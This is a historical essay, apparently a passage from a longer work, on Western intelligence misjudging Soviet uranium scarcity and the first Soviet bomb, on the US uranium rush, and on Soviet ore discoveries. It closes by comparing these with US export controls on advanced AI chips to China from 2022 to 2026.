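The scarcity premise also affected how the analysts expected Soviet engineers to run a reactor. Uranium yields more plutonium if it stays in the reactor longer, though at some technical risk. Arneson reasoned that a country short of uranium would be more willing than the United States to take that risk, and the forecast of the Soviet stockpile assumed twice as much plutonium per ton of uranium as the Americans had been extracting. He noted that without that assumption, the maximum stockpile might be only half as large. According to Lowenhaupt, the analysts considered 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium a reasonable yield. Reactor A yielded about 100 grams per ton, so the Soviet engineers used more uranium for each bomb than the Americans expected.

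### The inquest

On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, ORE issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. In the introduction to a collection of declassified documents on the test, Burr (2009) cites this as evidence of how far the office had lost touch with scientific intelligence. Another version of the paper, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, reported the explosion and contrasted its timing with mid-1950, the earliest date in the July estimate.

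Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, relied on the same comparison before the congressional atomic energy committee on 17 October. He called the mistake an "error of a few months" and did not think the agency had been taken by surprise. Senator McMahon then read out the most probable date, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Mid-1950 was only about ten months late, but in 1948 the CIA had called that date only "remotely possible", and the date it thought most likely was nearly four years late.

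Willard Machle, the agency's assistant director for scientific intelligence, had already blamed the ore figures. On 29 September he complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", meaning that the estimators had worked out the Soviet Union's domestic uranium supply "entirely on geologic reasoning", using prewar data.

Machle was right about the method, and the July figure for domestic ore was less than half of the true output. But most of the uranium missing from the estimate was in Saxony, outside the area he complained about. Western intelligence had far better access there than in Central Asia, since hundreds of thousands of Germans worked in the mines and many later went west. The estimators were wrong about Saxony because they believed the veins were nearly exhausted. This was also a geological judgment, similar to one the professors at Freiberg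 had made in 1945.

### The American timetable

In Steury's broader explanation, ORE used the American project as a framework because it had little direct evidence. In his view, the American experience gave no valid timeline for the Soviet Union, which had spies, German specialists and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

The June 1947 report was accurate about how long the Soviet Union would take to get from its first reactor to its first test, but wrong about when that period began. The United States had taken a little over 31 months, from December 1942 to July 1945. The report assumed that the Soviet Union was just reaching its first reactor and would then move at American speed, which gave a test date of January 1950. But the first Soviet reactor, F-1, had already started on 25 December 1946. Counted from that day, the American interval ends in early August 1949, three weeks before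 the Soviet test.

The analysts had evidence of F-1 but did not recognise it. In November 1946 the Soviet authorities sent Bitterfeld purity limits based on theory alone, and in February 1947 they replaced these with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realised that the new limits were based on measurements from F-1. At the time, he and his colleagues thought the measurements came from a small test assembly, and they dated the first reactor to the middle or end of 1947.

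That mistake of six months or more explains most of the error in the earliest date, and ore had little to do with it. The mistake does not explain the later date, 1953, and none of the surviving forecasts shows how the analysts arrived at that year. They must have assumed that the Soviet Union would work much more slowly than the United States had, and a shortage of uranium was their best-documented reason for thinking so. The ore figures probably misled them most here, because they gave the analysts grounds to dismiss the calcium evidence, which might otherwise have made them doubt the later date.

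### Spies, specialists and heavy water

Espionage certainly helped the Soviet project, saving it a year or two by Burr's estimate. Without it, the test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, later than ORE's earliest date but still two or three years before its most probable one. ORE made no allowance for spying. The CIA held until at least July 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project, even though the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on secrets from the project, had been arrested months earlier.

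German experts played a narrower part in the first Soviet bomb than many believe. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Declassified Documents* (2019) reports the common view that they, together with espionage, were largely responsible for the early test. Riehl's group helped set up the production of uranium metal, and he received a Stalin Prize for it. But Lowenhaupt found that the Germans at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, worked mainly on separating isotopes, which a plutonium bomb did not require.

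Western intelligence also knew a good deal about these German scientists and read their letters home. One letter from Riehl carried an Elektrostal postmark instead of the usual Moscow box number. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviet authorities had flown to Moscow for a job interview, fled west and reported that Riehl was already producing uranium on a large scale. The analysts gave little weight to this information. German scientists and spies both sped up the Soviet work, but according to Steury, the analysts believed that the lack of high-grade ore cancelled out any advantage from either.

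They also expected the wrong kind of reactor. In July 1949 Arneson cited "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, a moderator that can replace graphite, and said there were not even low-grade rumours of reactor-grade graphite. If the Soviet Union relied on heavy water alone, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that the project had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The calcium specifications hinted at this, since a graphite reactor needs purer uranium than a heavy-water one, but they were not conclusive because the Americans used equally pure uranium in both.

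Secrecy made all these questions harder. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, a study of Soviet concealment, counts ten closed cities with nuclear facilities. By March 1948, CIA field officers reported that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. Houghton concludes that American atomic intelligence failed at every stage, from collecting and analysing information to persuading policymakers. That seems fair for most of the Soviet programme, but the collectors did very well at Bitterfeld. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the calcium works there as the Russians did.

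Burr writes that ORE failed to consider this evidence, but Lowenhaupt remembers the analysts feeding the calcium figures into the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as fast as they could compile them. The June 1947 report supports him, since it considers the calcium carefully before setting it aside. Lack of attention higher up was still a problem, as ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none to the Soviet bomb.

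### The Urals and the export controls

Steury's article is the fullest account of the forecasts, but two of its claims about Soviet supplies are wrong. He writes that by 1946 the Soviet Union was exploiting uranium deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western analysts had missed. Histories based on Soviet documents place that year's domestic mines in Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus, and the output they give for those regions rules out a significant source in the Urals. The Urals did have the plutonium reactor near Kyshtym and the first enrichment plant, which may explain the mistake. Steury also writes that Soviet ore contained 1 or 2% uranium. The ore in Central Asia averaged 0.07%, so Soviet engineers succeeded with much poorer ore than he supposes.

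The other claim, made by Steury, is that from April 1946 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) placed comprehensive restrictions on equipment for producing uranium. Western governments did not set up CoCom until late 1949, after the Soviet test. The error probably comes from Lowenhaupt, who recalled that "we in the U.S." put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946. He was evidently using a later name for an American list. That list did stop an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. In 1947 the American command in Germany also halted shipments of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone.

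These obstacles hindered Bitterfeld, but they fell well short of a blockade. Between December 1946 and June 1948, a Soviet purchasing group at Amtorg bought about $3 million worth of American goods, apparently for the atomic project, including the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste. CIA analysts nevertheless assumed in March 1948 that the controls were working and that equipment shortages had brought Soviet atomic plants close to the limit of their capacity. Steury thinks this belief probably helped push the forecast back to 1953. Lowenhaupt doubted whether the controls had slowed the Soviet programme at all, but was sure they had forced Soviet and East European industry to start making the equipment itself.

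## The search after 1948 and the end of scarcity

In the late 1940s American analysts expected Soviet uranium to run short, while other American officials worried about their own supply. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb project from the army at the start of 1947, inherited almost no domestic uranium mining. Albrethsen and McGinley (1982) report in *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* that the Colorado Plateau then had 15 working mines with 55 men, who produced practically no uranium. The AEC gave prospectors a buyer, and fourteen years later American mills were selling it about 13,600 tonnes of uranium a year, nearly twice what the Manhattan District had collected from the whole world by January 1947.

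### A price for ore

In April 1948 the AEC guaranteed minimum prices for uranium ore. It left the mining and milling to private companies and acted as the only legal buyer. Prices started low, at 30 cents per pound of oxide for Colorado Plateau ore containing 0.10% uranium oxide, according to the Library of Congress (2021). The AEC raised its prices in 1949, and in March 1951 it more than doubled its price for good ore, as Invention & Technology's *The Uranium Rush* recounts.

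By then a miner could make money on ore that nobody would have called rich. *Uranium Hints For The Prospector And Miner* lists the payments. For ore with 0.20% oxide, the AEC paid $3.50 per pound of oxide, 50 cents a pound towards developing the mine, and six cents a mile for hauling each ton up to 100 miles. A ton of such ore held four pounds of oxide, so a miner 100 miles from the buyer received

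4 × ($3.50 + $0.50) + 100 × $0.06 = $22 a ton

A new mine could earn up to $35,000 more in bonuses on its first production.

The AEC also made prospecting cheaper. Several hundred geologists from the AEC and the Geological Survey searched the western states on foot, by drilling and from the air, and regularly published what they found. The AEC helped improve over 1,200 miles of road to the mines and opened ore-buying stations in districts that had no mill yet. Charlie Steen, the best-known prospector of the rush, started with a secondhand jeep and a broken-down drill rig, according to Utah History to Go's *Utah’s Uranium Boom*. In 1952 he found rich ore near Moab, Utah.

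The AEC paid its $10,000 bonus for new high-grade uranium mines only once, though popular accounts of the rush make much of it and some say that it went to anyone who opened a productive new mine. To qualify, a miner had to deliver 20 short tons of ore with at least 20% oxide from a place that nobody had worked for uranium before. The Lisbon Uranium Corporation delivered a single truckload from near Moab on 9 April 1958, two days before the offer expired. In 1948 the AEC had evidently hoped for another mine as rich as Shinkolobwe, but much poorer ore ended the shortage. The ore that the AEC's buying stations took in over the years averaged 0.31% oxide.

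The table converts Albrethsen and McGinley's figures for the AEC's purchases from American mills into tonnes of uranium.

| Year to 30 June | Uranium, tonnes | Average price per pound of oxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 89 | $8.53 |
| 1950 | 249 | $9.11 |
| 1951 | 492 | $10.10 |
| 1952 | 634 | $11.28 |
| 1953 | 744 | $12.35 |
| 1954 | 1,104 | $12.27 |
| 1955 | 1,635 | $12.25 |
| 1956 | 3,215 | $11.51 |
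| 1957 | 5,773 | $10.49 |
| 1958 | 7,753 | $9.45 |
| 1959 | 11,562 | $9.12 |
| 1960 | 12,612 | $8.75 |
| 1961 | 13,575 | $8.50 |

Output grew slowly for the first five years, because prospectors had to find ore and companies had to build mills. It then rose 18-fold in eight years while the price fell by almost a third. The prices support Brodie's 1946 argument that a government could afford poor ore. Even at the peak price of 1953, the 150 to 200 tonnes of uranium needed for a first plutonium bomb would have cost about $5 million to $6 million, or about 0.3% of what the Manhattan Project had spent.

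American reserves grew as Saxony's had. *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium*, written in about 1951 by McKelvey, Page and colleagues, put the country's known reserves of ore above 0.1% at only 2,800 tons of uranium. By the end of 1970 the AEC had bought about 134,000 tonnes from American producers, roughly fifty times as much. According to Time's *The Future of Uranium*, Jesse Johnson, the AEC's head of raw materials, counted three deposits of at least 100,000 tons of ore that were known before 1948 and at least twelve more found since.

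Part of the explanation is that uranium dissolves easily in water that contains oxygen, so groundwater can carry it through rock until conditions change and it settles out. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report described the conditions that make a minable deposit as special, and USGS's *Uranium, Its Impact on the National and Global Energy Mix* still does. But those conditions occur in many types of rock, and in the United States most often in sandstone, which covers much of the West.

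### Uranium from gold mines

South Africa's gold miners had already been digging up uranium for decades, so the country did not need a uranium rush. The gold ore of the Witwatersrand contains a few ounces of uranium per ton, which the mills had thrown away with the crushed waste. Groves had counted South Africa among the countries with large lower-grade deposits in his letter of December 1945. American and South African chemists began working on a way to extract the uranium in 1946.

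By 1949 they expected to succeed with any ore above 0.015% oxide, according to *South African Uranium*, Arneson's memorandum to the Secretary of State. This was less than a fifth of the grade of the ore from Soviet Central Asia. At that grade, a tonne of oxide would require at least 6,700 tonnes of rock, too much to mine for uranium alone. But uranium was worth extracting as a by-product, because the gold companies had already paid to bring the rock to the surface and grind it, and the uranium had to cover only the cost of the chemistry.

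Arneson thought South Africa might become the main source of uranium once the Congo's deposits ran out. The draft terms he described covered 10,000 tons of oxide at production cost plus profit and royalty. The seller could choose to deliver up to 1,500 tons of this at as much as $25 a pound, but no more than 150 tons a year. The rest could cost up to $9 a pound. The buyer was the Combined Development Agency, the new name of the Trust. The first plant opened in September 1952. The last one built under the agreement, at the Buffelsfontein mine, had recently opened when the British prime minister described it to Parliament in October 1957 (Hansard 1957).

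In April 1952 Robert Lovett, by then Secretary of Defense, called South Africa a rather uncertain source of uranium, according to State Department minutes. He thought its racial conflict might lead to serious unrest and possibly civil war.

### Shortage in a time of discovery

American officials began declaring the uranium problem solved long before these mines were producing. In December 1948 David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, told reporters that supplies were assured for "the indefinite future", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Uranium Supplies Assured for the Indefinite Future* (1948). A year later the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, said that two years of uncertainty had given way to assurance. *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* reports his view that the United States could keep making bombs even if war cut off supplies from the Congo,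 Canada or both.

Demand for uranium rose after the Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea, as the government enlarged the weapons programme in 1950 and again in 1952. The second expansion alone cost $3.4 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission (1952) told Congress that the new plants would eventually make 13 times as much plutonium as in 1947 and 24 times as much uranium-235. To supply them, the Commission wanted 12,500 tons of uranium oxide a year by 1960. It received 3,173 tons in 1952, 577 tons less than planned.

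The shortfall came from the Congo. Miners at Shinkolobwe had finished mining the open pit, and the ore was getting poorer. Officials expected only about 1,700 tons of oxide a year from the mine, a quarter less than the average for 1945 to 1951. It was still the largest single source of American uranium. *Security of the Uranium Ore Mining Area in the Belgian Congo* (Marshall, 1951) reported that the Pentagon had already spent months studying how to protect the mine and the route to the United States.

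According to the *Summary of Semiannual Status Report to the President*, the United States produced 32% of the uranium the AEC received in 1953, Canada 10% and overseas countries 58%. If American mills sold about 1,200 tons of oxide that year, the total was around 3,750 tons. This was less than half of what the AEC expected to receive in 1955 and less than a third of its 1960 goal.

Yet the weapons plants did not run out of uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission (1953) reported that it was meeting their needs despite the smaller shipments, partly by recovering uranium from Hanford's reactor waste. Used reactor fuel still contains nearly all of its uranium, and Hanford had been storing the residue in underground tanks. Washington had many times the uranium that a first bomb required, but not enough for the much larger arsenal it planned to build.

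Officials still expected the ore to run out. In the mid-1950s Johnson estimated that most of the known American deposits would be exhausted by 1962, even as he announced a "phenomenal development" in discovery. He compared known ore with rising output, as had the analysts who expected Saxony's ore to run out in a year, but he assumed that prospectors would find more and wanted them to do so quickly.

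Prospectors found far more uranium than the government wanted. Soon after the AEC promised in May 1956 to keep buying uranium through 1966, they made large discoveries in Wyoming, and the deposits around Grants, New Mexico, proved larger than previously known. According to Time, American ore output rose from 70,000 tons in 1948 to nearly three million tons a year. In October 1957 Johnson told the industry that the government no longer wanted production to expand. Time's *Freeze on Uranium* compared the announcement to a hydrogen bomb.

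In the year to June 1958 the AEC received 26,357 tons of oxide, more than double its goal for 1960, and well over a third of it came from Canada. Hansard (1958) records that in May 1958 the buyers agreed with South Africa to hold purchases at about the existing rate. In November the AEC limited its promise to buy after March 1962 to ore that companies had already found. It also warned the Belgians that it would probably not want Congolese uranium after 1960. In 1945 Groves had hoped to empty the Congo's deposits within ten years so that no one else could have them, but by the time the contract ended, the buyers had more uranium than they could use.

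Mines in South Africa, Canada and the United States produced about 34,000 tonnes of uranium in 1959, according to Hansen (1981), in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *World Uranium Reserves*. That was more than the Congo's total output by 1980, which Hansen puts at 25,600 tonnes. In North America alone, the early search parties had found more than 20,000 deposits, most of which were never needed. After military buying declined, the price fell below $5 a pound in the late 1960s.

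Much of the world had hardly been explored for uranium when the glut began. Prospectors started looking in Australia in 1947, in Niger in 1954 and in Namibia in 1966. By 1980 Australia and Niger together had about 450,000 tonnes of uranium in well-established, fairly cheap reserves.

### Soviet discoveries from the air

The Soviet government had funded a search since 1943, but its geologists needed longer to find large deposits. They discovered 55 deposits between 1943 and 1955, according to Ichikawa. Of these, 39 were small, and the government had removed ten from its books by 1955. Only three held more than 20,000 tonnes of uranium, two in Kazakhstan and one at Uchkuduk in Uzbekistan.

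New instruments made the search much faster. Uranium ore gives off gamma rays, which a detector can pick up at a distance unless too much soil or rock lies in the way. In the 1950s Soviet geologists mounted detectors on moving freight trains, and then on aircraft and helicopters, which could cover far more ground than a survey party on foot. Laverov and colleagues credit airborne surveys with opening four new ore regions between 1950 and 1960: by the Caspian Sea, near Lake Balkhash, around Kokchetav in northern Kazakhstan, and in the Kyzyl Kum desert.

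The Caspian deposits consist of fossil fish bones that had taken up uranium and phosphorus and settled in clay. The ore contains only 0.03 to 0.05% uranium, even less than the Central Asian ore of the 1940s. But workers could wash the bones out of the clay, which doubled or tripled the grade before any chemical treatment. Near Lake Balkhash the ore contained 0.1 to 0.3% uranium, similar to what American miners were selling to the AEC.

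By the early 1960s Soviet geologists estimated the country's reserves at 265,000 tonnes, about 190 times their estimate of January 1947. Detectors in aircraft could not find ore under thick cover, so in the 1960s and 1970s geologists relied more on theories of how deposits form. They found more large deposits, in Ukraine and east of Lake Baikal. Engineers also learned to extract uranium without digging, by pumping a solution down wells into wet, loose rock and bringing it back up with the uranium dissolved in it. A first trial in 1956 failed because they lacked a good material to capture the uranium from the liquid, and the method did not come into regular use until 1965.

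Ichikawa gives Soviet output in 1970 as 17,500 tonnes, of which only 1,800 went to peaceful uses. The 17,500 tonnes probably include ore from eastern Europe. Bukharin (1996), in *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia*, puts the combined output of the Soviet Union and its allies in the 1970s and 1980s at about 20,000 tonnes a year or more. He assumes that Soviet mines had produced a total of 295,000 tonnes by 1991, which Soviet mines alone would have passed in 17 years at 17,500 tonnes a year.

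Bukharin writes that the uranium shortage remained a major constraint on the Soviet programme until large new production centres opened in the 1960s and early 1970s, while Ichikawa dates the relief to the successful exploration of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The two accounts are largely compatible if finding ore is treated separately from mining it. Soviet geologists found the Melovoye deposit on the Caspian in 1954, and miners began to work it in 1964. Mining at Uchkuduk started in 1963. In 1945 Groves had expected Soviet low-grade ore to take ten years or more to develop, which was nearly right for these deposits but wrong for the ore used in the first bomb.

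Ichikawa also reports a claim that Soviet output nearly matched American output between 1956 and 1961. The claim is hard to believe, because American mills were selling more than 13,000 tonnes a year by 1961 and the biggest Soviet mines had not yet opened.

### The first bomb and the arsenal

A uranium shortage delayed the first Soviet reactor but did not prevent a first bomb. Without the German oxide, the bomb would probably have come several months to a year later. The shortage had a larger and longer-lasting effect on the size of the arsenal, though that effect did not begin immediately.

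In 1950 the mines working for the Soviet project produced ore containing 2,057 tonnes of uranium. At 56% recovery, this would have made about 1,150 tonnes of metal. Reactor A used about 340 tonnes a year in the early 1950s, so the project was short of reactors rather than uranium. Guskova, the doctor whose memoirs Ichikawa cites, wrote that the output of 1950 would cover only two years' needs. That would mean the mines were producing uranium twice as fast as the project needed it, though Ichikawa treats it as a sign of shortage.

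By 1969 the Soviet Union had 13 reactors making weapons material, with a combined power of 22,565 megawatts. Bukharin calculates that the last three, of 2,000 megawatts each, together needed 3,600 tonnes of uranium a year in the 1990s. At that rate all 13 would have needed about 13,500 tonnes a year, nearly 12 times the metal available from the 1950 ore supply.

Soviet engineers learned to get more plutonium from each tonne of uranium, partly by leaving fuel in the reactors longer. Bukharin estimates that the programme used 410,000 tonnes of natural uranium to make 177 tonnes of plutonium, or about 0.43 kilograms per tonne, compared with 0.1 kilograms at Reactor A. A bomb containing six kilograms of plutonium therefore took about 14 tonnes of uranium on average, instead of 60. American analysts had expected in 1949 that a country short of ore would do this, and they were wrong only about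 the timing.

The engineers also used the same uranium twice. Fuel from a plutonium reactor still contained 0.667% uranium-235, only slightly less than natural uranium, and they then enriched it. Bukharin finds that virtually all Soviet highly enriched uranium came from this recovered material. This let the Soviet Union build a second stock of explosive material without mining much more ore.

These measures eased the shortage but did not end it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many more weapons the Soviet Union would have built in the 1950s with unlimited ore, because it was also short of reactors, enrichment plants and much else. The ore shortage did not limit the arsenal permanently. Bukharin cites reports that the Soviet stockpile peaked at 45,000 warheads in the early 1980s, long after the new mines had opened. The American arsenal faced no comparable limit. The congressional atomic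 energy committee found, in a report that Time summarised, that uranium supplies would let the military have as many bombs as it thought necessary, given several years' notice.

By denying the Soviet Union ore, the Trust may have had some effect here that it did not have on the first bomb. The Congo delivered ore containing roughly 1,700 tonnes of uranium a year between 1945 and 1951, more than the metal Soviet plants could have made from all their ore in 1950. If Moscow had been able to buy the Congo's ore, Soviet reactors could have had ample fuel through the early 1950s. But Belgium joined the Western alliance in 1949 and would hardly have sold uranium to the Soviet Union even if the Trust had never existed.

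## Advanced chips as a modern chokepoint

The most advanced computer chips come from a handful of factories whose locations the industry knows, unlike uranium, which turned out to lie in many places where nobody had looked. Since 2022 the United States has treated such chips as a chokepoint, meaning an input that whoever controls it can withhold from a rival that needs it and cannot easily replace it. The rival is China, and American officials want to limit its compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

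### A short chain of suppliers

Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them by printing billions of transistors onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Leading chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory silicon that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. Customers that these companies turn away have almost no alternative suppliers.

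Only one of the five is American. The US government influences the others through diplomacy and through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. In 1944 the Trust needed a Belgian minister's signature to reserve the Congo's ore, whereas American law lets the Commerce Department restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to China. The controls would still work badly if allied governments resisted them.

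The chip supply chain is also more vulnerable to war than the Congo mine was. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, whereas no hostile army could reach Shinkolobwe. A war over Taiwan would cut off chips to both the United States and China, though China would probably suffer more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supplies.

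### From the 2022 controls to the rule on rented computing

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Washington had combined the same two methods in the 1940s, when it bought up uranium ore and withheld vacuum pumps. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines to the controls.

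The Biden administration went furthest in its last days, with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk sales, and sorted countries into three groups, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

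On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip Washington had approved for China. He argues that the export controls should stay because Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, cannot catch up with Nvidia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on 15 January. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but now judged each application separately. An exporter had to show that no American customer would wait longer for chips as a result, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each batch. Shipments of any model to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers. Like Groves's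 percentages, this cap is expressed as a share, so it does not limit China to a fixed number of chips.

In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached Chinese users (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) describes a plan that month to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

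The relief was small. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them and had no plans to ship more. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared US export controls. The sales figure and the chip count are hard to reconcile. Even at $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low, $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000. Nvidia may have booked many of the sales at another time, or the count in Hong Kong may be too high.

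In May 2026 Washington reminded exporters that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. But Chinese companies could still rent computing abroad on chips that belonged to someone else. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

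The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip power. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the rule applies to about 760 or more of them. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a risk that buyers would pass chips on. It repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The comparison with uranium

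*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the best-known comparison between compute and uranium, likening training an AI model to enriching uranium because each depends on an input that is difficult to produce and that governments could regulate. Officials can count chips and stop shipments because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, whereas other inputs to an AI model, such as data and algorithms, are intangible and easy to copy.

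Later writers used the comparison to argue for stronger policies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking each chip and preventing smuggling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could use export controls, a "chokehold on compute", to support a future international AI agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that chips resemble nuclear material in several respects, since both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, and come in countable quantities through a concentrated supply chain.

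These works compare chips with enriched uranium and draw on the non-proliferation system that governments built after the 1940s. The Trust tried to control an earlier stage, the ore, where a determined buyer could find substitutes. Chip factories are much more like enrichment plants than mines, because chip factories and enrichment plants are both expensive and hard to copy. The failure of the scarcity premise therefore does not refute the comparison, but it is a reason to doubt one inference people draw from the comparison, that an input few suppliers control today will remain in few hands.

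The history of enrichment is only partly reassuring. The Soviet Union built its own enrichment plants while the Trust was buying ore. Sastry and colleagues note that the modern system developed over decades in response to crises and remains contested.

*Superintelligence Strategy* adds that compute determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. That part of the analogy is weak. In 1949, the most important question was whether the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for one bomb, and after that, how many bombs it could build. The comparison with yield does not address whether AI has a similar threshold at which a rival has enough compute.

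Others object that the analogy makes control look easier than it is. A border guard can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but chips have no such signature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of this literature, reports a further difficulty that Sastry and colleagues raised themselves. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and once its developer publishes the file, anyone can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. The survey also covers a more hopeful argument by Baker, who concluded in 2023 from the record of nuclear arms control that inspectors could verify limits on AI if they concentrated on chips and prepared their methods early.

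*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, a paper from Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, argues that the controls are counterproductive. Chinese chip production rose as the controls tightened, and scarcity probably pushed Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods, which they published.

Each of the ways in which the Soviet project got round its shortage of ore has a counterpart in chips.

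### What China has and what it needs

The controls look successful when measured by share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself.

Groves's 97% of uranium output was a larger share, and the remainder was still enough for a bomb. So the absolute amount of computing power China has matters too. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

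Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of current chips. The chips Nvidia is shipping in 2026 average nearly four H100-equivalents each, so a cluster of 50,000 would have the computing power of about 195,000 H100s. On paper, China's stock would be enough for ten such clusters. A Chinese government that put everything into one project, as Stalin's did with the atomic bomb, would have enough chips for it.

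In practice the stock is spread across many companies, which use much of it to serve customers. The largest sites are also small by American standards. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The bigger difference is that AI has no fixed minimum requirement. Groves could name 100 tons as the smallest working stock for an atomic project, and that figure would have stayed valid for years. The leading AI developers keep using more compute for each new generation of models, so a Chinese cluster that could have trained the best model of 2024 would be too small to train the best model of 2026 by the same methods.

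### Weaker chips in larger numbers

Soviet engineers made up for poor ore by digging more of it, and Huawei similarly makes up for weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them. The table compares Huawei with Nvidia, using figures from Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Peak speeds are in petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) at the low numerical precision that suits AI.

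| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in 2026, H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips in one tightly linked system | 384 | 72 |

Cost alone would not stop China. For the same money, the Nvidia chip performs about 3.4 times as many calculations as Huawei's, though the better version of Huawei's chip, the Ascend 950DT, may move just as much data to and from memory. The Soviet government accepted a far greater cost disadvantage to use its poor ore, and expecting China to refuse the extra cost would repeat Groves's mistake.

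But seven weak chips do not fully replace one strong chip, because they have to exchange results constantly and sit idle while they wait for data. Huawei's software is also less mature, so its customers use less of the chips' speed. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training, but will train on Chinese chips at extra cost when they cannot get Western ones.

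Shipments within China show how far the substitution has gone. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000. If Kessler was right that hardly any H200s had arrived by July, most of the Nvidia chips must have been other models. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic suppliers together now have more than half the market. These figures count chips, which overstates Huawei's share of computing power because its chips are less powerful than Nvidia's.

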